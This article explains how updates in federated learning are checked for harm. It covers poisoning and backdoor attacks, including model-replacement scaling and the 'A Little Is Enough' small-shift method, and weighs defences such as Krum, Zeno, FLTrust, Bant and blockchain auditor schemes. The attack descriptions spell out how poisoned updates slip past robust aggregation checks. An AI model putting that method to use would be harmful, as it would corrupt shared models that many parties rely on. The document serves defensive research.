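# Using a small validation set to verify model updates in federated learning without a central authority

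## Federated learning and the problem of harmful updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because typed messages and private photographs would help to train a keyboard or an image classifier, but their owners have good reason not to upload them. Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and hospitals, insurers and drug companies have explored it among themselves. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues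 (2019) call the phone version cross-device, with up to ten billion devices, and the institutional version cross-silo, with between two and a hundred organisations.

Federated learning is attractive because it keeps each client's data private, but this also means that nobody else can repeat a client's training to check its update. A client can therefore send back arbitrary numbers. One defence is to test each proposed update on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training, and reject updates that make the model worse. A server that everyone trusts can do this easily. Without such a server, the participants must decide who supplies the examples, who runs the test and how to give the others reason to believe the reported result.

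### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the usual arrangement a central server runs each one, and Avent and colleagues divide the round into five steps. The server first selects clients, the participants that will train this time; phones typically qualify only while idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It sends them the current shared model, whose parameters form a long list of numbers $w$. Each client $i$ trains that model for a while on its own data and arrives at slightly different parameters $w_i$. It then returns its update, which is the difference:

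$$g_i = w_i - w$$

The fourth step is aggregation, which means combining the updates into one. McMahan and colleagues proposed Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each client by the number of examples $n_i$ it holds, out of $N$ for all the clients in the round:

$$g = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, g_i$$

The server weights each client's update by its number of examples, so a client with 600 of a round's 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.6. The server then adds the combined update $g$, scaled by the step size $\alpha$, to the shared model, $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, and starts the next round. Training a model for a phone application typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 phones in each.

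How similar the updates in a round are depends on how the data are distributed among the clients. If all the examples were shuffled and dealt out at random, each client's share would resemble a small sample of the whole, and the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID). Data on phones are not distributed this way. One owner texts in Portuguese and another photographs mostly dogs, so no single client's data represent the population. McMahan and colleagues treat such non-IID data as the normal case. The loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) on one client's examples may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the loss on everyone's, so two honest clients can send updates that point in quite different directions.

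### What one bad client can do

Suppose a model has a single parameter and three clients hold equal amounts of data. Two honest clients send updates of 0.9 and 1.1. If the third is also honest and sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. If the third is an attacker that wants an average of −10, it sends −32, because (0.9 + 1.1 − 32) / 3 = −10. To get −1,000, it sends −3,002. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that, whatever fixed non-zero weights a server uses to add up the updates, one client can make the result equal any vector. The attacker must know the other updates to hit its target exactly, but here it could get close by guessing that they are near 1.

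Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, a term from distributed computing. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the term covers machines with faulty hardware and malicious machines that may know the whole system and collude.

Poisoning means sending updates intended to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it. An attacker can corrupt its training data and then train normally, for example by relabelling every apple as a banana (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*). It can also write the update directly, which does more damage. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) points out that corrupted data also produce a corrupted update, so a defence that inspects updates may catch both kinds of attack.

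Some attackers want the model to fail at everything, while others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs they chose and doesn't affect the model's ordinary performance. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that makes an image classifier label cars with a racing stripe as birds. The attacker trains a backdoored model locally, then scales up its update so that averaging replaces the shared model with something close to the attacker's. One attacker selected in one round brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled 8 of them reached 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who could only corrupt training data needed to control 400.

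Researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. Experiments often assume about 20%, which would mean 200,000 infected devices among a million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded in 2022 that plain averaging protects real deployments well enough. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) disagree in *XFED*, arguing that malware can spread through malicious apps or software updates and that infected phones can do harm without communicating with one another. In a ten-hospital consortium, an attacker would need to control only two members to reach 20%, though Mouri and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to break into several well-guarded institutions.

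### Rules that compare updates with one another

The standard defence replaces the average with a calculation that a few extreme values cannot shift far. If two more honest clients join the example with updates of 0.8 and 1.3, and the attacker still sends −32, the plain average is −5.58, while the four honest clients alone would average 1.025. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, here 0.9. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest few values of each parameter and averages the rest; dropping one at each end gives 0.93. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may be Byzantine, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one attacker, each score uses two neighbours. The update −32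 scores above 2,000 and the update 0.9 scores 0.05, the lowest of the five, so Krum selects 0.9. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates.

All of these rules need a majority of honest clients, as does any other rule of this kind. If half the clients send +1 and half send −1, the updates alone aren't enough to tell which half is lying. Even with an honest majority, there is a limit to how accurate a rule can be. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates. They show that, with $f$ Byzantine clients out of $n$, no rule can bring the worst-case ratio below $f/(n-2f)$. With 2 Byzantine clients out of 10 the minimum is one third, with 4 it is 2, and with 5 no guarantee exists. Because the minimum error is a multiple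 of the honest variance, the guarantee weakens as the clients' data diverge. For a standard class of problems with IID data, Yin and colleagues show that the error due to a given fraction of Byzantine machines shrinks only as each machine holds more examples, not as more machines join.

A worse problem is that an attacker can do harm without sending an outlier. If the attacker in the five-client example sends 0.85 instead of −32, its update falls between 0.8 and 0.9, has the lowest Krum score of the five, and becomes the shared update. This differs from the honest average by only 0.175, but an attacker can cause such a difference in every parameter, in any direction it chooses, in every round.

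Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this into a method of attack. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are corrupt. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie further out than its own. According to a table of the normal distribution, two honest clients will probably lie beyond a value 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, so all 24 corrupt clients send that value. If two do lie beyond it, the median is the attacker's value. The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation from its own clients' data alone.

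Their experiments used IID data, which ought to favour the defences. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they corrupted 20% of the clients and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. The model's best accuracy, 59.6% with no attack, fell by two thirds under Krum and by 45% under the trimmed mean. It fell by 28% under plain averaging, less than under any of the defences, because averaging diluted the corrupt updates with the honest ones. Small shifts could also plant a backdoor. With 24% of clients corrupt, a model trained to read handwritten digits under Krum responded to the planted pattern as the attacker intended every time, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.2%.

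Harmful updates are easier to hide when clients' data are non-IID. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes how Krum can switch between subgroups of honest clients, or mistake an attack placed in the middle of them for the consensus. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they miss a change that is small in each parameter but large across all of them.

Newer attacks need even less information. In Mouri and colleagues' attack, each corrupt client works alone and estimates how far it can deviate from how much the shared model changes between rounds. With 20% of 50 clients corrupt, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points under the median, 51 under the trimmed mean and 22 under MultiKrum. It fell by about 9 under FLTrust, which gives the server a small clean dataset (a root dataset) to check updates against. A survey of defences in *Physics-Attested Federated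 Learning* (2026), a paper on protecting water systems, likewise finds that an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and the honest data can keep its updates within the honest clients' variance.

An update's distance from the others is an imperfect measure of harm. A hospital with unusual patients may send a useful update that lies far from the rest, while the 0.85 above lies close to the rest and harms the model. The direct approach is to apply the update to a copy of the model and measure how well the copy does on examples that nobody trained on. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure of the comparison rules to the lack of any "root of trust". Any client might be malicious, so the server cannot use the clients' updates to verify one another. Validation data give the server an independent standard, but somebody has to hold those data. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust wherever a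 clean root dataset is available, but they also object that it breaks a founding principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data.

### The jobs of a central server

All the results above take an honest server for granted. Blanchard and colleagues do so in a footnote, where they add that several machines could replicate the server so that no single one is a point of failure. McMahan and colleagues concede that clients must place "some trust" in it. That trust covers at least five jobs:

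1. **Admitting participants.** The server decides who may take part and picks the clients for each round. An honest majority means something only if somebody controls who counts as a client. Otherwise one attacker can pose as many participants, which is a Sybil attack, and Mouri and colleagues note that emulators and virtual machines make fake clients fairly cheap.
2. **Holding validation data.** Whoever assembles the test examples decides what counts as harm, since the test cannot register damage on a kind of input that the examples leave out.
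3. **Judging updates.** Someone runs the test and accepts or rejects each update, and must see the update to do so. Updates can leak private data. In a simple text model, McMahan and colleagues observe, the non-zero entries can reveal exactly which words a person typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, closes that leak. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, it also stops anyone from inspecting a single client's contribution.
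4. **Combining updates.** This is arithmetic, and anyone who holds the accepted updates can redo it.
5. **Publishing the result.** Clients start the next round from whatever model the server sends them, so they rely on it to send everyone the same one, with the accepted updates in it.

"Without a central authority" can mean taking any of these jobs away from the server. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) describes a peer-to-peer design in which clients exchange updates with their neighbours and each combines what it receives, so nobody combines or publishes on behalf of the whole group. Other designs use a smart contract, a program that many computers on a blockchain run in parallel, to add up the updates, or have a committee of participants judge them. Avent and colleagues warn that some authority may remain in these designs, because somebody still has to choose the model,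 the training algorithm and its settings, and somebody has to debug failures.

Readers learn little from the word "decentralized" unless they also know which of the server's jobs have moved elsewhere and who does them now. For example, a blockchain might add up updates publicly while a single company supplies the validation set, in which case the company would still decide which updates are accepted.

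## Scoring an update on held-out data

Suppose for now that one trusted server holds the validation set and scores each client's update. It can apply the update to a copy of the model and measure how much the validation loss falls, or it can train the model briefly on the validation set and check whether the client's update points in the same direction as the resulting update. For small steps, the two measurements are almost the same, and both become unreliable when the validation set is small and honest updates improve the model only slightly.

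### The drop in loss

Let $L(w)$ be the average loss of the model $w$ on the validation examples. The server computes $L(w)$ before applying the update and $L(w + \alpha g_i)$ after, then takes the difference. It could compare accuracy instead, but accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, while the loss also changes when the model becomes more or less confident.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, added a penalty on the size of the update:

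$$s_i = L(w) - L(w + \alpha g_i) - \rho\,\|g_i\|^2$$

Here $\|g_i\|$ is the length of the update and $\rho$ is a small constant, 0.0005 in the experiments. If an update lowers the loss from 0.70 to 0.66 and has a squared length of 20, it scores 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. An update with a squared length of 100 that lowers the loss by the same amount scores −0.01. The score penalizes length because the server will sometimes accept a bad update, and a small one does less harm and is easier for the honest updates to cancel.

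The server sorts the $n$ updates by score, drops the lowest $b$ and takes a plain average of the rest. It chooses $b$ in advance, and $b$ must be at least the number of Byzantine clients, $f$. The server estimates the loss on a small random batch that it draws only after all the updates have arrived, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to the examples.

Rules that compare updates with one another need an honest majority, but Zeno's theory needs only one honest client. Suppose three of five clients are malicious, so that $b = 3$ and the server keeps two updates, and the two honest updates score 0.05 and 0.02. Whatever the attackers send, the best of the five updates scores at least 0.05 and the second best at least 0.02, because attackers can push an honest update down the ranking only by sending one that scores higher. In general, the $k$-th best update overall scores at least as well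 as the $k$-th best honest update. With a single honest client, the server keeps one update, which scores at least as well as the honest one even if an attacker sent it.

The method pays for this in two ways. Xie and colleagues' bound on each round's progress includes a noise term,

$$\frac{(b-f+1)(n-f)}{(n-b)^2}\,V$$

where $V$ is the variance of the honest updates. If the server guesses the number of attackers exactly, so that $b = f$, the term becomes $V/(n-f)$, which is what averaging the honest updates alone would give. With 20 clients and 12 attackers that is $V/8$. If the server plays safe and sets $b = 16$, the term rises to $2.5V$, twenty times as much. If it sets $b$ below 12, the guarantee no longer applies. So the server doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need a good estimate of how many clients are dishonest, which is not something it can easily find out.

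The second problem is that the proof treats the loss on the validation batch as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the new model, as Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trial and Trust*. That would be correct for a model fixed in advance, but the server used the same batch to choose which updates went into the new model. If 20 clients all send random noise, about half of the updates will lower the loss on any given batch by luck, and the top-ranked one almost certainly will, without improving the loss on the whole population. This objection does not affect the ranking argument, which concerns only scores on the batch. It does undermine Xie and colleagues' conclusion from the proof that the rate of convergence does not depend on how noisy the validation estimate is, so that one example would be enough in theory.

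A validation batch of one image worked in Xie and colleagues' experiments with Zeno, though the conditions were fairly forgiving. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to 12 of them faulty, and a validation batch of 4 images per round. The faulty clients either trained on systematically wrong labels or sent the honest update with its sign reversed. With 12 clients sending reversed updates, every method except Zeno diverged. Shrinking the batch from 4 images to 1 slowed training only slightly. But the server drew new images each round, so it used far more than four over the whole run. In the non-IID experiment, Xie and colleagues assumed that the server had access to the entire training set, which a federated server by definition doesn't. The faults were also crude. Neither kind changes the size of an update, and with 8 faulty clients out of 20, even plain averaging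 worked well against the reversed updates because the honest ones cancelled them.

Later methods have kept the ranking. *FedGreed* (2025) sorts the clients' models by their loss on the server's data and selects greedily from the top. As above, the justification is that an attacker's model can come first only if it does better on that data than at least one honest model. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) likewise assumes one honest client per round and an uncompromised server. The protection in both methods depends on how closely the loss on the server's examples matches the loss that training is meant to reduce.

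### Agreement in direction

In Cao and colleagues' FLTrust, the server trains on the root dataset as a client would, producing its own update, $g_0$. It then processes the clients' updates in three steps, without testing any of them directly on the root dataset.

First it computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and its own. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server replaces any negative value with zero, and the result is the client's trust score:

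$$t_i = \max(0, c_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

Next it stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of its own, $\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$. Finally it averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i t_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the server's own update is (1, 0), and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (−3, 4) and (5, 12). The first client is honest. The second client's update points against the server's, and the third's is mostly perpendicular to it.

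The honest update has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The opposed update has length 5 and a cosine of −0.6, so its trust score is 0 and it gets no weight. The sideways update has length 13 and a cosine of 5/13, or about 0.38. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.38, 0.92). The trust scores add up to 1.18, which gives the honest update 68% of the weight and the sideways update 32%. The combined update is (0.67, 0.70).

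A plain average of the three updates would have been (0.93, 5.53), so FLTrust has removed most of the damage. But the client that sent the sideways update still holds about a third of the weight, because the server's examples contain no information about the second parameter. For the same reason, the method lets through the honest client's 0.6 in that direction, which may reflect real information that the root dataset lacks. If the attacker had sent (5, −12) instead, it would have received the same trust score, and the combined update would have been (0.67, 0.11), with most of the honest client's movement in the second parameter cancelled. Five clients sending copies of the sideways update would have held 71% of the weight.

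Cao and colleagues tested the method with each part removed in turn, on handwritten digits with non-IID clients. The full method had an error rate of 5 to 6% whatever the attack. Without the clipping at zero, the error was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. Even when every client is honest, negative scores inflate the whole step because they shrink the sum that the server divides by. In the example, the sum would fall from 1.18 to 0.58. Without the rescaling, the method held up against most attacks but reached 94% error when attackers multiplied their updates by a large factor. A server that trained only on its 100 root examples got 21% of the digits wrong, so the clients' updates improved the model.

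Cao and colleagues reported their main results in 2020, using 100 root examples and 20% malicious clients by default. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error of 16% with no attack. Under an attack they designed against FLTrust with full knowledge of the system, FLTrust's error was 20%, compared with 90% for plain averaging, 82% for the median and 69% for the trimmed mean. Backdoor attacks against FLTrust succeeded at most 3% of the time on all six of their datasets. Their main claim was that, with fewer than 100 root examples and 40 to 60% of clients malicious, FLTrust could still train models as accurate as those plain averaging produced with no attack. They acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist.

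The trust score rarely excludes an update entirely. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of attacks on federated fine-tuning, ran FLTrust with ten clients and found that all ten received a positive score in every round of every run. The attacks still had a success rate near zero until every client was malicious, and accuracy with no malicious clients was about 97.6%, the same as under plain averaging. The protection in that setting therefore came from the weighting and from the rescaling, which kept malicious updates from being longer than the server's own. In one case, with half the clients malicious, the success rate rose from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50, as one might expect if a little of each malicious update gets through every round.

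### Why the two scores nearly agree

For a small enough step, the loss changes in a straight line. Its gradient $\nabla L(w)$, the vector of its slopes with respect to each parameter, gives the change to first order:

$$L(w) - L(w + \alpha g_i) \approx -\alpha\, \nabla L(w) \cdot g_i$$

If the server in FLTrust takes one gradient step on the validation examples, with step size $\eta$, its own update is $g_0 = -\eta \nabla L(w)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

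$$L(w) - L(w + \alpha g_i) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\eta}\, g_0 \cdot g_i = \frac{\alpha}{\eta}\, \|g_0\|\, \|g_i\|\, c_i$$

The drop in loss is roughly the cosine multiplied by the length of the client's update and by factors that are the same for every client. Once the server has rescaled all the updates to the length of its own, their lengths are the same too, so ranking them by loss or by cosine gives the same order.

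To see how close the agreement is, put the current model at (0, 0) and let the validation loss be half the squared distance to the point (1, 0). The gradient step with $\eta = 1$ is then (1, 0), the server update from before. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the three clients' updates give these figures:

| Update | Cosine | Loss drop, update as sent | Loss drop, rescaled to length 1 | First-order estimate, rescaled |
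|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Opposed (−3, 4) | −0.60 | −0.425 | −0.065 | −0.060 |
| Sideways (5, 12) | 0.38 | −0.345 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

After rescaling, the exact drop and the estimate differ by only 0.005 in each row. As sent, the sideways update has a positive cosine but is so long that it overshoots and raises the loss. A loss test therefore catches oversized updates that a direction test would pass, which is why FLTrust needs its rescaling step. Zeno's size penalty also corrects for length. Without it, a first-order estimate would give the sideways update as sent a loss drop of 0.5, more than six times the honest client's.

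The approximation also reduces the computation the test needs. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) tests updates in asynchronous training, where the server handles each update as soon as it arrives. The server has no other updates to rank each one against, so it needs a fixed threshold. Running the model on validation examples for every update would also take too much computation. Instead, the server computes the gradient $v$ of the loss on a validation batch, rescales the client's update to the length of $v$, and accepts it if the first-order drop, minus the size penalty, is at least $-\alpha\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. It reuses $v$ for the next several updates, so each check takes one dot product. With a batch of 128 images and a new $v$ after every ten updates, the server processes on average 12.8 images per update, compared with 128 for the client.

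With the rescaling, Zeno++'s rule reduces to a minimum cosine:

$$c_i \;\ge\; \frac{\rho}{\alpha} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

The experiments used $\rho/\alpha = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. When the validation gradient $v$ is large, the server accepts almost any update with a positive cosine similarity to it. The threshold falls as training converges and the gradient shrinks. Once $\|v\|^2$ is below about 0.1, the server accepts every update, though rescaling limits the harm by keeping those updates small.

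Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ by setting aside 2,500 CIFAR-10 images for validation and sharing the rest among ten clients. When eight of the ten sent the honest gradient reversed and multiplied by ten, the model trained with Zeno++ still made reasonable progress. Unprotected training failed, as did Kardam, the only earlier defence for asynchronous training. Training on the 2,500 images alone did badly. Zeno++ wasted a lot of work by rejecting about half of the honest gradients, even on IID data, where honest clients ought to be easiest to recognise. Kardam rejected nearly 99% of them.

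### How small the validation set can be

Some of those rejections come from sampling noise. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $m$ random examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. At 80% accuracy, this is 4 percentage points on 100 examples and about 1.3 points on 1,000. A server that compared two models on different examples would struggle to detect a two-point difference at either sample size.

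Testing the model before and after the update on the same examples is much less noisy than using different examples, because most predictions don't change and their noise cancels. Only predictions that flip between right and wrong affect the measured difference in accuracy. If a fraction $q$ of the $m$ predictions flip, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{q/m}$. With 5% flipping, that is 2.2 percentage points on 100 examples and 0.7 on 1,000.

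An honest update early in training might improve accuracy by several points, and even 100 examples will usually confirm it. Late in training, the gain from one update might be a tenth of a point. Suppose that 5% of predictions flip, and that the server rejects any update that breaks more predictions than it fixes and tosses a coin when the numbers are equal. The chance that it wrongly rejects an honest update is then about:

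| True gain of the honest update | 100 validation examples | 1,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33% | 8% |
| 0.1 points | 48% | 44% |

In the bottom row, the test does little better than chance. The server would need 200,000 examples to reduce the standard error to half of a 0.1-point gain. If only 1% of predictions flipped, which is more realistic near the end of training, it would need 40,000, most of the CIFAR-10 training set. Measuring loss instead of accuracy helps because every example then contributes something, but the size of the benefit depends on how much the change in loss varies across examples.

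Comparing directions has the same problem. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and estimating it from the root dataset adds random noise of length 3. In a model with many parameters, random noise is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so the cosine between the server's update and the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{1+9}$, or 0.32. If training then shrinks the true gradient to 0.1 and the noise stays the same, the cosine falls to 0.03, and an honest client's trust score becomes hard to tell from that of a client sending an irrelevant update.

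The server can respond by tolerating small losses, but an attacker can then aim for damage just within that tolerance in every round. Zeno needs no threshold because it ranks the updates and keeps the best $n - b$, however small the differences between them. However, the ranking is mostly random when those differences are mostly noise.

Cao and colleagues proved that, for any number of malicious clients, the final FLTrust model is within a bounded distance of the best one. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a root dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of root examples but grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 100,000 parameters and 100 root examples, the ratio of the square roots is about 32, so the theorem offers little reassurance about neural networks with tiny root datasets.

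Experiments with very small root datasets have nonetheless succeeded. On non-IID digits, Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough to defeat the attacks, with only slight gains beyond that. The server probably did not need to detect differences of tenths of a point, because most of the attacks were large. A reversed update early in training raises the loss by far more than the noise, and the server has thousands of rounds to recover from wrongly rejecting updates. The root examples also came from the same distribution as the clients' data, and FLTrust did much worse when the root dataset was heavily skewed towards one class. The right size therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A hundred representative examples may be enough to stop crude sabotage, but they are far too few to tell which of two honest clients helped more late in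 training.

### Bant

Molodtsov and colleagues designed a method, Bant, around the fact that honest updates sometimes raise the loss. Like Zeno, it starts from the drop in loss on a small set held by the server. Where Zeno discards a fixed number of updates and treats the survivors equally, Bant gives each client a weight in proportion to its drop, and it carries part of that weight over from earlier rounds:

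$$\omega_i^{t} = (1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1} + \beta\, \frac{\max(0, \theta_i^t)}{\sum_j \max(0, \theta_j^t)}$$

Here $\theta_i^t$ is the drop in loss from client $i$'s update in round $t$, and $\beta$, which the paper sets to 0.5, controls how quickly earlier rounds lose influence. If no update lowers the loss, every client gets an equal share in place of the fraction.

If a client with a weight of 0.3 sends an update that raises the loss, its weight falls to 0.15 and the server leaves the update out of that round. If the client earns a 40% share in the following round, its weight returns to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.275. A single unlucky batch therefore excludes the client for one round but has little lasting effect on its weight. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can build up weight by behaving well and then use it to push through a harmful update. As a safeguard, they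 leave out any update that raises the loss in the current round, but this does not stop a harmful update that lowers the loss on the server's examples.

Their convergence proof needs only one honest client in each round. Its bound includes an error term, missing from Zeno's proof, that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$ as the validation set grows. Because the bound is on the squared gradient, the corresponding error in the gradient itself shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, the same rate as in FLTrust's theorem. The guarantee weakens as honest clients become scarcer. With one honest client out of ten, one term of the bound is ten times as large as when all ten are honest. In a variant called AutoBant, the server searches for the client weights that give the lowest validation loss after the combined update. This improves the theoretical rate, but in practice the search leaves attackers with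 small positive weights, which made training less stable under some attacks.

The experiments in the same paper are also the harshest published test of the older methods among those discussed here. Ten clients, each with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a standard network, and the server held 500 images. These are the accuracies the models reached, in per cent, where 10% is what guessing would give:

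| Attack | Malicious clients | Zeno | FLTrust | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.0 | 76.7 | 86.4 |
| Reversed updates | 40% | 83.8 | 25.4 | 85.6 |
| Reversed updates | 60% | 41.0 | 10.0 | 84.6 |
| Small shifts (*A Little Is Enough*) | 40% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 85.6 |
| Half the honest average, reversed | 70% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 72.5 |

Zeno failed partly because of its settings. Molodtsov and colleagues had it drop three updates per round, but every attack in the table involved at least four malicious clients, so its guarantee did not apply. This is a fair criticism of a method that needs to know the number of attackers, but it makes the comparison of the scores themselves less fair.

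FLTrust's results are harder to explain. A direction test should catch a reversed update, and Cao and colleagues reported good results on the same images with 60% of clients malicious. The length of the local training is a more plausible reason than the one Molodtsov and colleagues give, that FLTrust relies on an honest majority, because neither its algorithm nor its theorem requires one. Cao and colleagues' clients took a single gradient step per round, whereas each client here made a full pass through its 5,000 images with Adam, which rescales every parameter separately. After that much training, the small-step argument no longer guarantees that an update from 500 images points the same way as an honest update from 5,000. FLTrust scored 76.7% with no attack, 13.5 points below plain Adam, which suggests that the server's own update was a poor guide even without an attack.

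With no attack, Bant finished 3.8 points behind plain Adam and 4.6 behind Zeno. Molodtsov and colleagues chose the settings for the rival methods, so tuning may explain part of the gaps under attack.

They also had five hospitals train a model to detect heart abnormalities from electrocardiograms. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, each model's score was the square root of its sensitivity times its specificity, which is zero if the model gives every patient the same answer. With no attack, Bant, FLTrust and Zeno scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.92. With two malicious hospitals making small shifts, Bant scored 0.95 and the other two scored below 0.02. This time Zeno was dropping two updates per round, the right number, so it did not fail because of a wrong guess about the number of attackers. The server tested updates on 100 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection, so none of the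 five hospitals had to share its patients' data.

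## The shared test set and who assembles it

The simplest way to do without the server is to give every validator a copy of its validation set. Honest validators who test the same update on the same examples will get the same accuracy, apart from rare rounding differences between chips. If they used different examples, their scores could differ even if they were all honest. With a shared set, a validator who reports 71% when the others get 84% has made a mistake or lied, and anyone with a copy of the set can check by rerunning the test.

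*Trustworthy Blockchain-Assisted Federated Learning* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called T-BFL. According to *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026), every node in T-BFL holds the same public dataset, tests each peer's update on it and uses the results to calculate the peer's reputation, so any node can reproduce any other node's score.

T-BFL assumes that a suitable public dataset exists. If none does, someone has to make one. *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2021) proposes a design for connected vehicles in which the task publisher (the party that commissions the model) supplies the test set to all the validators. The validators then check one another, but the task publisher alone still decides what counts as a good update.

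### Auditors who pool the clients' data

In *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain*, Zhang, Hua and Qian (2023) get the examples from the clients instead. Their system, BDFL, has neither a server nor a single shared model. Each client trains its own model, swaps models with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. Before averaging, it can ask a committee of auditors to test a neighbour's model. Any device with access to the blockchain can become an auditor by depositing collateral, which it loses if it reports too many wrong results. The design assumes that attackers control no more than a third of the auditors, and at least two thirds must sign each verdict.

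The auditors begin with a public validation set and an initial model. They then ask clients for samples of their data, using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one record. They run the initial model on each contribution and discard the contribution if the model does much worse on it than on the existing set. They add the rest to the validation set. The auditors repeat the collection during training because clients gather new data and new clients join.

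To judge a model, each auditor measures its accuracy and sends the result to a smart contract. The contract discards results that are far from the majority and averages the rest to get $A$. It compares $A$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of model accuracy over the latest 20 epochs, and rejects the model if

$$A < \mu - 2\sigma$$

Suppose the recent mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 1 point. A model that scores 77% fails, and its sender's reputation halves, say from 0.5 to 0.25. A model that scores 79% passes and leaves the reputation unchanged. A model that scores 82% raises it by $0.01 \times (A-\mu)/\sigma$, or 0.02, so the sender would need 13 results that good to get from 0.25 back to 0.5.

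Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients on one desktop computer. With 30% of them malicious, the reputation system limited the loss of accuracy to 0.73% on handwritten digits and 2.49% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.28% and 19.20% without it. A client that attacked in only five rounds was not excluded until about round 95. The experiments varied the number of malicious clients but did not include corrupt auditors or poisoned contributions to the validation set, so they did not test the parts of the design that replace the server.

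The threshold is also very loose while the model is learning fast, because it depends on recent accuracy. If accuracy has climbed steadily from 40% to 80% over the last 20 epochs, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation about 12 points, so a model with 36% accuracy would pass.

Once accuracy levels off, the rule becomes harsh on honest clients. If their scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% will fall below the threshold by chance. At a reputation of 0.5, the average loss from those failures (0.0057 per test) exceeds the average gain from good results (0.004). An honest client with unusual data, whose models typically score one standard deviation below the mean, would fail 16% of its tests and move towards expulsion. In the experiments, honest clients' reputations rose, probably because accuracy was still improving and new models tended to beat the average of older ones. An attacker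 can send models that score 78.1% indefinitely without penalty.

Averaging the auditors' results also weakens the main advantage of a common set. If the auditors hold identical copies, honest results are identical and averaging is unnecessary. If their copies differ because they collected data separately, the contract must tolerate small differences, which lets colluders report slightly false results without being detected. Suppose the threshold is 78% and seven honest auditors out of ten measure 77.5%, so the model should fail. If the other three report 79.5% and the contract doesn't treat that as an outlier, the average is 78.1% and the model passes.

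### What a common set costs

Someone has to collect and label the examples. Cao and colleagues consider this cheap for FLTrust, which needs only about 100. Google had employees type on Gboard to build such a set for next-word prediction, and a company can hire people to label some digits. Labelling a hundred heart recordings takes specialists, though, and a group of equals must also agree on who does the work and why the others should believe the labels. Cao and colleagues say FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, either by an insider or because the examples came from the internet. They suggest having the company's own employees make the set, which isn't an option for a group with no central organisation.

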